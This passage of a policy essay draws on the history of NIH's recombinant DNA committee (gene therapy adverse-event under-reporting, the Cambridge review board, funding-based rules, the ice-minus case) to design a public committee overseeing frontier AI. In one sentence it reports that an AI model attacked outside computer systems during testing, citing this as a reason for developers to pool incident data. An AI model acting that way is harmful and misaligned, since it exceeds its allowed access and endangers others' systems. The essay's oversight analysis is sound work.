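After the death, NIH asked every registered researcher using adenoviruses in patients for safety data. The replies described 691 serious adverse events, a category that includes deaths, life-threatening episodes, unplanned hospital stays and lasting disability. Researchers had previously reported only 39 of these to NIH, leaving 652 (94%) unreported. *Gene Therapy*, a web page listing Representative Waxman's letters on the subject, shows that on 31 January 2000 he asked NIH for copies of those 652 reports. California Healthline's *HUMAN TRIALS* reported in March that NIH had raised the count for adenovirus trials to 970 and found another 100 events in other gene therapy trials.

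These figures are correct, but people often misread them. The 652 counts violations of the reporting rules, not people injured by gene therapy. Researchers had to report any serious event during a trial, whatever its cause, and many of the patients were already gravely ill. Amy Patterson, who ran the NIH office responsible, told senators in *Statement of Amy Patterson, M.D.* (2000) that most of the reported events came from the patient's disease, from other drugs such as chemotherapy, or from known effects of the virus such as fever. California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY: Reports Disclose 691 Deaths and Illnesses* wrongly describes all 691 events as the result of gene therapy.

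Some of the failures to disclose were still serious. Steinbrook describes a trial at another medical centre that stopped in June 1999 after three of its first six participants, all terminally ill with cancer, died. NIH found out only after Gelsinger's death. BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999) reported that one investigator had asked NIH officials and committee members to treat a death as confidential.

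According to the Institute of Medicine, many investigators had sent their reports to the FDA and not to NIH. The FDA could stop a trial, but the law prevented it from publishing information that companies had submitted as proprietary. NIH could publish what it received but had received very little.

People disagree about whether the committee's loss of power made under-reporting worse. Doris Zallen, a member, had warned in December 1995 that investigators might stop reporting if NIH gave up approving trials, which it did in 1997. Many people told the NIH working group that the change had made the committee's recommendations look unimportant. Patterson replied that the duty to report came from the NIH Guidelines and had not changed. Her view has some support, because the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, reported that the 691 events went back seven years, so the under-reporting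 probably began before 1997.

Patterson testified that by 1995 many of the risks that first worried the public about gene therapy had not materialised. The missing reports also weaken that reassurance, because officials who made the judgement at the time were probably working from files with large gaps.

### Stopping trials, improving them and pooling their data

A review committee can prevent harm by stopping bad proposals, improving weak ones, and spotting dangers that show up only when someone compares many trials.

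The best evidence that the committee stopped any trials is a handful of delays. A notice in the Federal Register (1995) describes a plan to inject people who had malignant glioma, a brain cancer, with their own genetically modified tumour cells. The committee voted 16–0 to defer the plan until the investigators had done more studies. They agreed a design for those studies with one of the committee's reviewers in August 1995 and submitted a revised plan in October. The first human gene transfer trial that the committee backed, in 1988, also had to wait for safety data. According to the Institute of Medicine, the investigators had been reluctant to share the data because they feared that doing so would hurt their chances of publishing.

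None of these cases was an outright refusal. By 1995 the committee had backed 113 trials by the NIH working group's count, or 149 by Patterson's. Harold Varmus, then the NIH director, worried that some of the trials it reviewed were scientifically weak. The prospect of a public review may have deterred the worst proposals, but nobody can count proposals that were never submitted. At least one US investigator went abroad to avoid the committee, attempting gene transfer in patients in Italy and Israel in 1980, and later lost access to NIH funding.

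After 1997 the committee often couldn't have stopped a trial. The FDA had to decide on an application within 30 days, but the committee met every three months, so investigators could legally treat patients before the committee had discussed the plan. In 2000 the NIH working group recommended that no one enter a trial until the review was complete.

The evidence that the committee improved trials is better. In a single afternoon, it placed five conditions on the OTC trial, including changes to the design, the choice of patients and the consent form. But investigators could resist. At the same meeting, several members wanted a Texas team to split its trial in breast and ovarian cancer into two, so that the results of one could guide the other. The team refused, partly because of the cost, and the committee approved the plan unchanged by 11 votes to 5. It's hard to know how much harm the changes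 investigators accepted prevented, because nobody ran the original versions of the trials for comparison.

The strongest case that the committee's reviews prevented harm rests on its pooling of data. After Gelsinger's death, a working group of the committee examined safety data from more than 70 adenovirus trials with over 1,200 participants. At a public meeting in December 1999, scientists from rival universities and companies shared their results and found that they couldn't compare doses properly because laboratories measured the virus differently. The committee advised continuing the research with more caution, common standards and closer patient monitoring. Its full report, *Assessment of Adenoviral Vector Safety and Toxicity* (2002), came out just over two years after the meeting.

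The meeting also informed people outside the field. Gelsinger's father, Paul, had defended the investigators until he attended it. He later wrote that he learned there that the treatment had never worked in people.

The FDA was able to act on the immediate danger without the committee. Within weeks of the death, its staff had identified 12 similar research programmes and started phoning their sponsors. They agreed dose limits and put one trial on hold for exceeding them. The committee contributed by comparing the trials in public and continuing to do so. In 2004 NIH and the FDA opened a shared public database, which covered more than 1,000 trials by 2013. A board drawn from the committee's clinical members met every three months to look for patterns in the adverse events. *Future Oversight of Recombinant DNA Research* (Gostin, Altevogt and Pope, 2014) argues that the committee's reviews of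 individual trials rarely added value by then, but lists this pooling of information across trials among the functions worth copying for other technologies.

Even so, pooling results from similar trials earlier might not have saved Gelsinger. When the FDA asked the sponsors of those trials, none had seen a reaction like his. Animal studies gave a better warning, since the virus did little harm up to a certain dose but quickly became dangerous above it. Wilson later told the committee that future trials might need to raise the dose in smaller steps.

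### What AI developers would have to report

An AI committee could copy the pooling of safety data most easily. Individual gene therapy trials were usually too small to reveal a rare reaction. An AI developer has far more data on its own models but sees little of what goes wrong at its rivals. If one company's model attacks outside computer systems during a test, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did, the others need to know so they can check their own models for the same behaviour.

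Every frontier developer would need to report serious incidents, including those in testing and internal use. The reports should go directly to the committee as well as to any regulator, since a regulator may have to keep them secret. The duty also needs limits. NIH at first demanded immediate notice of every serious event, but some events went unreported and some reports were irrelevant. BioCentury's *RAC retreats a bit on adverse events* (2000) reported that the committee had come to favour immediate reports only for events related to the gene therapy. That rule is weak because the investigator decides which events are related. For AI, a reasonable compromise would be to require an immediate report whenever the model might have contributed to the harm, and a regular summary of everything else. The summary should say how widely people use the model, so that the committee can compare incident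 rates as well as totals.

Companies will want to keep some of what they report secret. NIH proposed to treat no adverse event report as a trade secret, according to comments from BIO, the US biotechnology industry's trade group. An AI committee couldn't publish every report in full, because some would explain how to carry out an attack, but it could publish those reports without the dangerous details. It should also use the same form and deadlines as the regulator. NIH aligned its reporting rules with the FDA's and expected better compliance as a result, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2001).

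An AI committee could also improve safety plans, provided developers hand over their full test results, including the bad ones, and report later changes. A company might agree to release a model with a particular safeguard and then remove that safeguard, much as the Pennsylvania team went back to using the liver artery. If a company has promised to pause when a model crosses some danger threshold, it should tell the committee as soon as the model crosses it. Someone also has to check what developers report. California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY: Senate Hearing Investigates Violations* reports that officials had relied on written reports from scientists because they had too few staff for inspections.

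Of the committee's functions, stopping dangerous projects has the least support in its record. An AI committee's advice could stop a project in time only if developers had to give notice before each stage of review and wait for that stage to finish, and if an official had the legal power to enforce these requirements.

An AI committee would have an advantage in judging its own work, because testers can run an AI model with and without a proposed safeguard in a sealed environment and measure the difference. Nobody could ethically have run the OTC trial both with and without the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's changes to see which version hurt fewer people. An AI committee that routinely asked for safeguard tests would have better evidence of whether its reviews prevent harm than a run of years without a disaster.

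## What gave the committee's decisions public legitimacy?

The committee's decisions won acceptance partly because people could watch it work, object in writing and get an answer. City councils, courts and Congress also examined the rules, and some of them could have stopped the research. An AI committee could copy most of this open procedure, though it would have to hear some evidence in private.

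### How NIH opened the process

No law required NIH to hold a public hearing before issuing its first Guidelines. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recalls that when the committee finished its draft on 5 December 1975, its chairman, Hans Stetten, left the room to phone him. Stetten came back with drooping shoulders and told the members, "He wants to have a public hearing on them". Fredrickson hoped a hearing would ease the growing tension over the research and prepare NIH to defend its decision, but many people resented the idea.

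After the hearing in February 1976, NIH published the transcript and the letters it had received. By 1978 the public record ran to four volumes and 4,015 pages, and about 600 public libraries held it. The record was also useful in court, where a federal judge refused in March 1978 to block an NIH safety study, finding that NIH's environmental impact statement had "taken a hard look" at the consequences of the experiments.

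The 1976 Guidelines set no procedure for changing them, and according to Fredrickson, opponents came to attack this omission more than the rules themselves. NIH made the next revision far more public. Carlson and Goldhaber (1977), in *Recombinant DNA*, describe an overflow crowd at the hearing that December, where committee members had to defend their draft. In July 1978 NIH published a new version, with a document explaining each change and why it had rejected other suggestions. Talbot reports that NIH mailed these to more than 2,500 people and received 170 responses in 60 days. Peter Libassi, the chief lawyer of NIH's parent department, then chaired another hearing. Fredrickson thought this last stage added only a few weeks, and that afterwards even the fiercest critic could not complain of a lack of consultation.

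From 1979 anyone could propose a change to the Guidelines. NIH printed the proposal in the *Federal Register* at least 30 days before a committee meeting and invited comments. The committee discussed the proposal and the comments in open session, let members of the public speak, and voted. The responsible official then published a final decision. Minutes were available from NIH. NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* (1990) record that the committee had also held regional hearings. A *Federal Register* notice for a December 1997 meeting limited the audience to the space available, but offered a summary and a list of members to anyone who asked.

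Critics could count on a published answer from NIH, though not on getting their way. In July 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, proposed to abolish the committee and end NIH's approval of individual gene therapy trials. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) responds to the 71 written comments point by point. Of the 61 that dealt with abolition, 41 opposed it, including every patient or consumer group that took a position. Varmus kept the committee, citing its historical importance as a public forum. The comments on ending trial approval split 24 to 23 against his plan, but he went ahead, explaining that people often mistook NIH's approval on safety grounds for an endorsement of the science.

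### Members from outside science

In 1978, NIH enlarged the committee to 25 voting members, with at least six places for people from fields such as law. According to Fredrickson, NIH was also changing the committee's job. The old committee had judged the science, and NIH had considered policy in a separate second stage. The new committee was to do both, so it needed members qualified to discuss both. The power to appoint members also moved from the NIH director to Joseph Califano, the secretary of NIH's parent department, although the director had it back by 2011.

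Several scientists protested, according to the National Library of Medicine. Paul Berg, who had organised Asilomar, was among those who feared that laypeople would not understand the science. But the molecular biologists behind the 1976 rules had gaps in their own knowledge. Fredrickson writes that they had especially lacked advice from experts on infection, who knew better how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. The 1978 revision brought in scientists from more fields as well as non-scientists.

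Public members chosen by officials may still defer to the experts they serve with. A board that had no research scientists is a better test of what laypeople can do.

### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory, the second-highest level of physical containment, in the crowded city of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been picking fights with the university for years, called a public hearing for 23 June, the day NIH released its Guidelines. According to *Current Opinion*, an article from the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People, the city council then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. At the same meeting it voted to create a review board and asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set it up. It later extended the moratorium by another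 three months.

Sullivan (1976) told the council why he had rejected two kinds of board. If he mixed supporters and opponents with neutral citizens, the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. If he appointed biologists, he would struggle to find any who had not already made up their minds. He chose nine residents instead:

- the city's health commissioner, as chair
- a businessman who had once been mayor
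- a former city councillor
- a structural engineer
- a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- Sheldon Krimsky, who helped run an urban policy programme at Tufts University

Later accounts put the board's membership at seven or eight, and by January the former mayor, Daniel Hayes, was chairing it. The board was not perfectly neutral. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People, which had campaigned for public involvement.

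The board met twice a week that autumn. It heard Harvard and MIT scientists explain their planned experiments and staged public debates between the two sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, then deliberated for 25 hours. The members saw themselves as a citizens' court and wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines, with some additions. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's work to Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*. Wald's praise is stronger evidence of the board's legitimacy because the board had decided against him.

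The council turned almost all the recommendations into law on 7 February 1977. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci first tried to ban the research completely, then joined a unanimous vote when that failed. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) went beyond the federal rules in several ways.

| Subject | NIH Guidelines of 1976 | Cambridge ordinance of 1977 |
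|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Institutions with NIH funding | Everyone working with recombinant DNA in the city |
| P3 experiments | Biological containment depended on the experiment | At least EK2, a weakened host, every time |
| Experiments riskier than P3 with EK2 | Permitted in a P4 laboratory, apart from a few kinds | Banned |
| Outside members on an institution's own committee | No requirement until 1978 | At least one, approved by the city |
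| Further oversight | NIH | A city committee that reviewed proposals and visited laboratories |
| Penalty | Loss of funding | $200 a day and possible closure |

Institutions also had to try to detect whether engineered bacteria survived in their workers' intestines, and to report any unusual illness to the city.

These rules hindered scientists. Scheffler quotes the MIT virologist David Baltimore complaining that the city forbade work that was "legal by NIH" standards. Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready. Meselson thought the rule on weakened hosts was strict enough for P4 work. The city's oversight also lapsed for a time. The council accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978, and by 1979 the city's committee had lost too many members to function.

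Biogen, a biotechnology firm, helped to revive local oversight in Cambridge. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and one of its executives argued for Cambridge because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while neighbouring towns were still unpredictable. The firm accepted health monitoring and annual inspections, and in April 1981 the council passed a revised ordinance by 8 votes to 1. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured about five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company's president had to answer officials' pointed questions and take samples from nearby sewers, but Biogen's new production plant opened the following year. Cambridge Day reports that the city's committee still exists and that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there.

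Trust in the rules was only part of the reason Cambridge accepted biotechnology companies. The city had lost much of its manufacturing and wanted jobs and tax revenue. Before a vote on another company, Vellucci privately told its chief executive that he would "roast" him at the hearing but wanted the firm in the city.

### Writing the gene therapy questions in public

The committee used a similar open process when it took up gene therapy, this time with scientists and non-scientists drafting the text together. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2021), by LeRoy Walters, Robert Cook-Deegan and Eli Adashi, reconstructs draft by draft how the committee wrote its questions for investigators. It is partly an insider's account, since Walters was a member of the working group.

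NIH published the plan for the group in the *Federal Register* in January 1984 and appointed its 15 members that summer. Four were laboratory scientists and three were clinicians. The other eight were ethicists, lawyers and public policy experts, so non-scientists were in the majority. The group discussed a 13-page draft at its first public meeting on 12 October. The full committee suggested improvements later that month, and in November the group produced a shorter version. NIH published it in January 1985 and asked for comments.

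Only 15 comments arrived, and most raised minor technical points. The draft still had no formal statement on the most controversial question, whether the committee would consider germline changes, which patients could pass on to their children, unlike changes to the body's other (somatic) cells. Many people were worried about germline changes. In June 1983 an organisation run by the activist Jeremy Rifkin had published a letter against germline engineering signed by 51 religious leaders and theologians, and a senator had it printed in the *Congressional Record*.

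On 1 April 1985 three members of the group, a laboratory scientist, an ethicist and a lawyer, wrote a paragraph over lunch. It said that the committee would not "at present" consider germline proposals but would "review and approve" somatic ones that answered its questions satisfactorily. That afternoon another member, the gene therapy researcher W. French Anderson, proposed promising only to "consider for approval", and the group agreed. The full committee adopted an expanded version on 3 May, and NIH published it in August. The policy remained in place, with only minor rewording, until 2019.

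The written comments seem to have had little influence on this paragraph. The committee's mixed membership mattered more, as did years of outside argument that made the question hard to avoid. The open records were valuable because they let anyone who doubted the committee's motives see how the wording had changed and who had changed it. Walters and his co-authors also think the committee's offer to review trials prevented the creation of a new regulatory agency, which several leaders in Congress wanted.

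### One committee or several?

The national committee would have struggled to win this acceptance on its own. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes about five years of recrimination after the scientists reached agreement at Asilomar, with angry town meetings, bills in Congress and lawsuits. The committee was already at work for most of that time.

Unlike neighboring Cambridge, Somerville had no university laboratories doing recombinant DNA work and so had never held its own inquiry. In early 1981 a company called the Genetics Institute asked to open a laboratory there. The NIH Guidelines had been in force for more than four years, and one of the company's founders offered to swallow anything the laboratory made, but the 200 or so residents who turned up were not reassured. The city refused a permit and considered a ban, so the company went to Boston and then, in 1982,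 to Cambridge. Some Cambridge residents had been frightened of Biogen too, but their city had an established way of settling the matter, and nobody came to object when Biogen applied to expand in 1982.

Other places held their own inquiries. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in Issues in Science and Technology, name six more cities, from Ann Arbor to San Diego, where civic groups worked out local rules instead of simply adopting the federal ones. Fredrickson worried at the time about a patchwork of conflicting laws. That danger was real, but the national Guidelines limited it by giving each city a text to start from. Unlike the committee, the cities could refuse the research outright. When a body with that power examined the Guidelines for months and then built on them, its verdict was more credible than NIH's own assurances.

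### A review behind closed doors

NIH has since reviewed other dangerous research in near secrecy. A federal committee examines proposals for work that could make a virus or bacterium more likely to cause a pandemic. *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article by U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group critical of such research, describes the system in early 2023. The committee deliberated in private, and its members' names were unknown outside government, except to a few people in Congress and on NIH's biosecurity advisory board. In five years, the NIH institute that funded most of this work had sent the committee only three projects.

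In draft recommendations, members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity complained that NIH's vague internal procedures were letting risky projects through, and they asked for more transparency to build public trust. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made similar criticisms. It found no clear standard for deciding which projects to refer, so it couldn't tell whether three referrals were too few. GAO also asked several times for the committee members' names and never got them.

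The committee's chair, Chris Hassell, said that NIH staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in this research. The threats are a serious reason to protect people, but they don't explain why even the auditors could not have the reviewers' names. Without the names, outsiders can't check whether a reviewer has a stake in the work.

When critics accused NIH of carelessness in the 1970s, Fredrickson could point to thousands of pages of objections and replies. Officials defending the pathogen committee's reviews had no comparable record. Open meetings might still not have kept that committee out of controversy, because it would have been drawn into the argument over the origin of COVID-19 anyway.

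### What an AI committee could discuss in public

Recombinant DNA research also involved trade secrets. Whale (1977), in *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute*, warned that the bills then before Congress would expose companies' plans to competitors through federal advisory committees and the outside members of local ones. In January 1980, NIH added a section to the Guidelines that let companies submit their work voluntarily and set out how NIH would protect their confidential information. Companies used this process to seek permission for large-scale production of insulin, growth hormone and interferon, and the committee recommended approval after studying the proposals. Fredrickson admitted that NIH had limited power to protect the data, but this evidently did not keep companies away. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their local committees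 with NIH.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act would let an AI committee close part of a meeting to protect trade secrets or classified information. The committee should decide what to close based on the type of information, not case by case, so that every frontier model is discussed in at least one open session.

| Information | Where to discuss it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model's intended uses, the safety tests chosen and the results that would block release | Open session | Outside experts can spot a missing test |
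| Whether the model passed, and how members voted | Open session | The public can hold members to account |
| Training methods and unreleased products | Closed session | Rivals could copy them |
| Step-by-step details of an attack the model can carry out | Closed session | Someone could repeat it |
| The model weights | Neither | Testers need access to the model, but members don't need the files |

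Closed sessions would make companies more willing to share bad results and would keep instructions for an attack out of the transcript. But independent experts could not challenge the evidence presented there, and the public could not hear it. Jesse Gelsinger's father changed his mind about the trial that killed his son after he heard researchers discuss their results at an open meeting. A similar discussion about an AI model might well take place in private.

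Some of this loss is avoidable. Public members should attend the closed sessions and see everything the scientists see, because they would be the only people there representing outsiders. The committee could also invite critics who agree to keep the details confidential. A company will be tempted to label anything embarrassing a trade secret, so it should have to justify each request for a closed session to an official, who would publish the general reason for any closure. The committee should publish a summary of its conclusions, including any dissent, and release the full transcript once disclosure is no longer dangerous.

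In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed a form of delayed release for papers on nuclear fission. Journals would accept the papers, record who had made each discovery, and hold back the sensitive ones until it was safe to print them. Some journals did so. But Aidinoff and Kaiser recount that Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, took them as confirmation that nuclear weapons were possible, and pressed their government harder to act. If an AI committee held closed sessions only for alarming models, rivals and attackers would learn from the announcements which models to look at. The committee should therefore hold a closed session for every model, even when there is little to discuss.

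Other questions need no secrecy, such as how much risk the public should accept in return for a more capable model, and which failures should automatically delay a release. A citizens' panel like the one in Cambridge could hear both sides of these questions in public, and it would avoid the problem Sullivan foresaw with experts who had already taken sides. From the start, the Cambridge board had an elected body that was waiting for its answer and could turn it into law, and a panel on AI would need one too.

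## Would a rule tied to government funding reach AI developers?

A rule tied to government funding would mostly not reach AI developers. NIH could impose its Guidelines because the biologists who did recombinant DNA research depended on its grants. The companies that build frontier AI get their money from investors and customers, so a threat to withdraw federal research funding would mainly affect universities, which don't build frontier models. The government has other ways to put pressure on the companies, but they can fairly easily refuse the ones that need no new law.

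### A condition attached to a grant

NIH had no general power to regulate laboratories. The law it relied on for the Guidelines let it conduct, promote and fund research into disease. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (Sirica, 1984), a ruling on the first planned outdoor release of engineered bacteria, the trial judge remarked that NIH had no relevant statutory standards to enforce. But NIH could choose what to fund and on what terms. This kind of authority is called funding-based jurisdiction, and it applies to an institution only because the institution accepts government money. An institution could therefore avoid the rules by declining the money.

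The 1976 Guidelines covered only research that NIH conducted or sponsored, so a university biologist could run a restricted experiment with a foundation's money even if colleagues in the same building had NIH grants. In December 1978, NIH extended the penalty for violations, the possible loss of NIH funding, to all recombinant DNA research at the institutions it funded. The plant pathologist Steven Lindow, for example, needed NIH's permission for a field test at the University of California that NIH was not funding. Pendorf (1985) explains in *Regulating the Environmental Release of Genetically Engineered Organisms* that the university's other NIH support brought the test under the rules. The change also gave administrators a reason to police their staff, since one careless researcher could cause colleagues to lose their grants.

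Tying the rules to funding gave NIH strong influence over researchers in the 1970s, because NIH dominated the funding and most of the people who could do the work were in universities, with few companies to move to. Researchers soon could not avoid the Guidelines by changing sponsors within the government either. The National Science Foundation, the Defense Department and the federal energy research agency formally adopted them within months, and by 1984 most other federal agencies required compliance too.

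NIH was reluctant to use its main penalty, cutting off funding. Hammond (2020), in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, a briefing for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that in more than 40 years NIH never cut off an institution's recombinant DNA funding, even when a university's biosafety committee had not met for years. NIH was harder on individuals, and the investigator who attempted gene transfer in Italy and Israel in 1980 lost access to NIH money. According to Hammond, NIH spared universities because punishing one would have cast doubt on NIH's own judgement in funding it. The size of the penalty probably mattered too. Stopping a university's research over a missed meeting would have been disproportionate, whereas Cambridge could fine a laboratory $200 a day.

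### What Congress left undone

A company with no NIH money could ignore the Guidelines. Congress held hearings on the problem, and members introduced at least twelve bills (Vandenbergh, 1986, *The Rutabaga That Ate Pittsburgh*), but none became law.

The main proposals of 1977 and 1978 differed over who should regulate the research. Representative Paul Rogers wanted the health secretary to apply federal safety rules to everyone, while Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a new national commission. Members of Congress also disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local ones. Scientists lobbied hard against the tougher proposals, new evidence made the research look safer, and Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in the autumn of 1977.

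The exemption for private companies lasted mainly because Congress lost interest, not because it had decided they were safe. Support for the recombinant DNA bills faded as the feared hazards failed to appear. Recent evidence about AI models is less reassuring, so the failure of those bills is only weak evidence that an AI bill would fail in the same way.

### Why companies complied anyway

Many companies followed the Guidelines voluntarily, and Pendorf gives two reasons. If an experiment hurt someone, a company that had followed the only official standard would be in a better position in court. Visible compliance also gave cities less reason to write their own, possibly stricter, rules. When the committee considered making the Guidelines voluntary for everyone, the biologist David Baltimore similarly warned it that the change might lead to tougher local regulation.

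Both reasons depended on the power of another body, a court or a city, to compel compliance. The Cambridge ordinance covered every laboratory in the city, and Maryland and New York passed state laws that reached private research. Elsewhere, as Pendorf notes, no federal law prohibited any privately funded recombinant DNA experiment, including the release of engineered organisms outdoors.

It's hard to tell how complete the voluntary compliance was. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their biosafety committees with NIH, while Vandenbergh puts the size of the industry at more than 300 companies. These figures show that NIH had no formal contact with much of the industry, but they don't give a compliance rate, because some companies probably did no recombinant DNA work and others may have followed the rules without registering. In a 1984 report, congressional staff warned that some companies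 might avoid the committee because a review could delay their products.

### The ice-minus case

Lindow's field test showed how differently the law could treat a university and a company doing nearly the same thing. Some common bacteria carry a protein on which ice crystals form, so plants that host them suffer frost damage at temperatures they could otherwise survive. Frost cost US farmers $1 billion to $3 billion a year. Lindow deleted the gene for the protein and planned to spray the altered "ice-minus" bacteria on a row of potato plants in northern California, where they would compete with the natural kind for space and food.

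The 1978 revision let the NIH director, on the committee's advice, make exceptions to the original ban on releasing engineered organisms. The committee put off a decision on Lindow's first proposal because of questions about its environmental effects, then unanimously backed a modified version, which the director approved in June 1983. Opponents argued that some insect pests killed by frost might multiply if the natural bacteria disappeared, and that those bacteria may also help rain to form. Lindow's laboratory tests suggested that the altered bacteria could not displace the natural ones unaided, but farmers might spray the altered ones over whole regions.

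Jeremy Rifkin's Foundation on Economic Trends sued in September 1983 under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions before making them. In May 1984 Judge John Sirica blocked the experiment and barred NIH from approving any other release by an institution it funded. He objected that NIH had lifted a ban without setting any criteria for exceptions, though he did not claim to know whether the bacteria were dangerous. As far as Sirica could tell, an applicant only had to persuade the director and, "hopefully", more than half of the committee.

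In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (Wright, 1985), decided in February 1985, the appeals court for the District of Columbia kept the block on Lindow's test until NIH completed an appropriate environmental assessment. An environmental assessment is a short public document with enough evidence to show whether the agency needs to prepare a full environmental impact statement. The court lifted the wider ban on approvals as too broad, but warned that it would be proper to block any other experiment that NIH treated so carelessly.

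Vandenbergh writes that the judges faulted NIH in particular for failing to consider how the bacteria might spread. They did not yet require a general study of all such releases, but thought one might become necessary as applications increased. One of the three judges, George MacKinnon, thought the risk was minimal and criticised the foundation for not objecting during NIH's own review.

None of this gave NIH any power over companies. Since 1978 NIH had offered to review private experiments at a company's request, but its advice was not binding. Sirica left these reviews out of his order because NIH neither funded the experiments nor had authority over them, and the appeals court did not change that. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported a related ruling in which a federal court held that NIH could review industry proposals but did not have to.

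Critics called the exemption a "gaping loophole". Daniel Adams, president of Advanced Genetic Sciences, predicted it would drive scientists out of universities and into industry. His company had asked NIH in March 1984 to approve a field trial of ice-minus bacteria. It eventually got its permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had legal power over pesticides.

| | University of California | Advanced Genetic Sciences |
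|---|---|---|
| Plants | A row of potatoes | 2,400 strawberry plants |
| Approval | NIH, June 1983 | EPA, November 1985 |
| Basis of the agency's authority | The university's NIH funding | A pesticide statute |
| Result in court | Blocked until NIH assessed the environmental effects | Allowed to proceed |

The court found that the EPA permit complied with the pesticide statute, according to ELR's summary of the second case, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). But Monterey County imposed a moratorium that forced the company to find another site. EPA also fined the company after discovering that it had already tested the bacteria on trees on its roof without permission. The first authorised field tests took place in 1987.

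The company came under binding federal control because an old pesticide law happened to cover bacteria sprayed on crops. Older laws sometimes cover AI products in the same way, as when a developer sells diagnostic software as a medical device. A general-purpose model may not fall under any of them until someone uses it for a particular purpose.

Rifkin's group could sue over Lindow's test because NIH had made a federal decision. When a company only asked for advice, there was no such decision to challenge. If an AI committee reviewed private models by invitation, outsiders probably couldn't challenge its reviews either, unless Congress gave them a right to object.

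### Where the money for AI comes from

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent well over $300 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. NIH's whole budget is about $48 billion a year. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the academic research in computer science, has about $9 billion a year for all the sciences it supports. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since the companies' data centres also run ordinary cloud services, but the gap is too wide for a more careful comparison to change the conclusion.

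If the National Science Foundation copied the 1978 rule, any institution with one of its AI grants would have to submit all its riskiest AI work to a national committee. Universities would comply because they need the grants, but a frontier developer with a small grant could give it back. The rule would then put the most paperwork on the researchers with the least computing power, including many who study AI safety, and give them another reason to leave for industry.

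A funding rule would be more useful where AI research overlaps with a field that still depends on federal money. Biology is the obvious example, and the government has just written such a rule for it.

### The 2026 policy on dangerous biology

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could seriously damage society. If a project only might have such a result, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) dates the policy's release to 28 July. Agencies have until January 2027 to write their detailed guidance, and an earlier suspension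 of funding stays in force until the new system is ready.

The policy descends from the 1978 rule, with better means of enforcement. An institution that breaks it can lose its current federal funding and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not dangerous. Grant recipients must accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, which makes it easier to sue an institution for fraud if it knowingly gives a false assurance. These powers address part of Hammond's complaint about NIH, though the agencies that award the grants would still have to punish their own grant holders.

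The policy is weaker than the NIH Guidelines on privately funded research. Under the 1978 rule, privately funded experiments at an NIH-funded university had to meet the same containment standards as its other experiments. The policy requires a university with federal life sciences money to check all its research in the field, whoever pays for it, and to report any dangerous privately funded work to its main federal funder each year. But the funding ban does not cover that work, and the policy only "strongly encourages" the university to have procedures for stopping it.

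Institutions without federal funding don't have to follow the policy, but ignoring it may count against them if they later apply for a federal grant or contract. The U.S. government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research by US entities would require a new statute. NIH may face the same limit in its current overhaul of the Guidelines. Marsico (2026), in *National Institute of Health Launches Biosafety Modernization Initiative*, quotes a New York State safety official who wants to know whether the new rules will cover research without federal funding.

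Most AI work falls outside the ban. Researchers may build and use software that designs new forms of a pathogen, as long as the work stays on a computer and involves no country or institution on the government's list of concerns. The restrictions apply once a research proposal includes plans to make or alter the organism. A reasonable argument for this limit is that a design on a computer can't infect anyone. But a design is easy to copy, and the laboratory that eventually makes the organism may have no federal funding to lose.

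In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA, Nextgov reports. Such a law would apply to DNA suppliers whether or not the customer had a federal grant, and whether a person or an AI model had designed the sequence.

### Could anything replace the grant?

The government also buys AI. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The department could make review by a national committee a condition of such contracts. The contracts are small compared with what these companies spend, but they also bring prestige and access to other public buyers.

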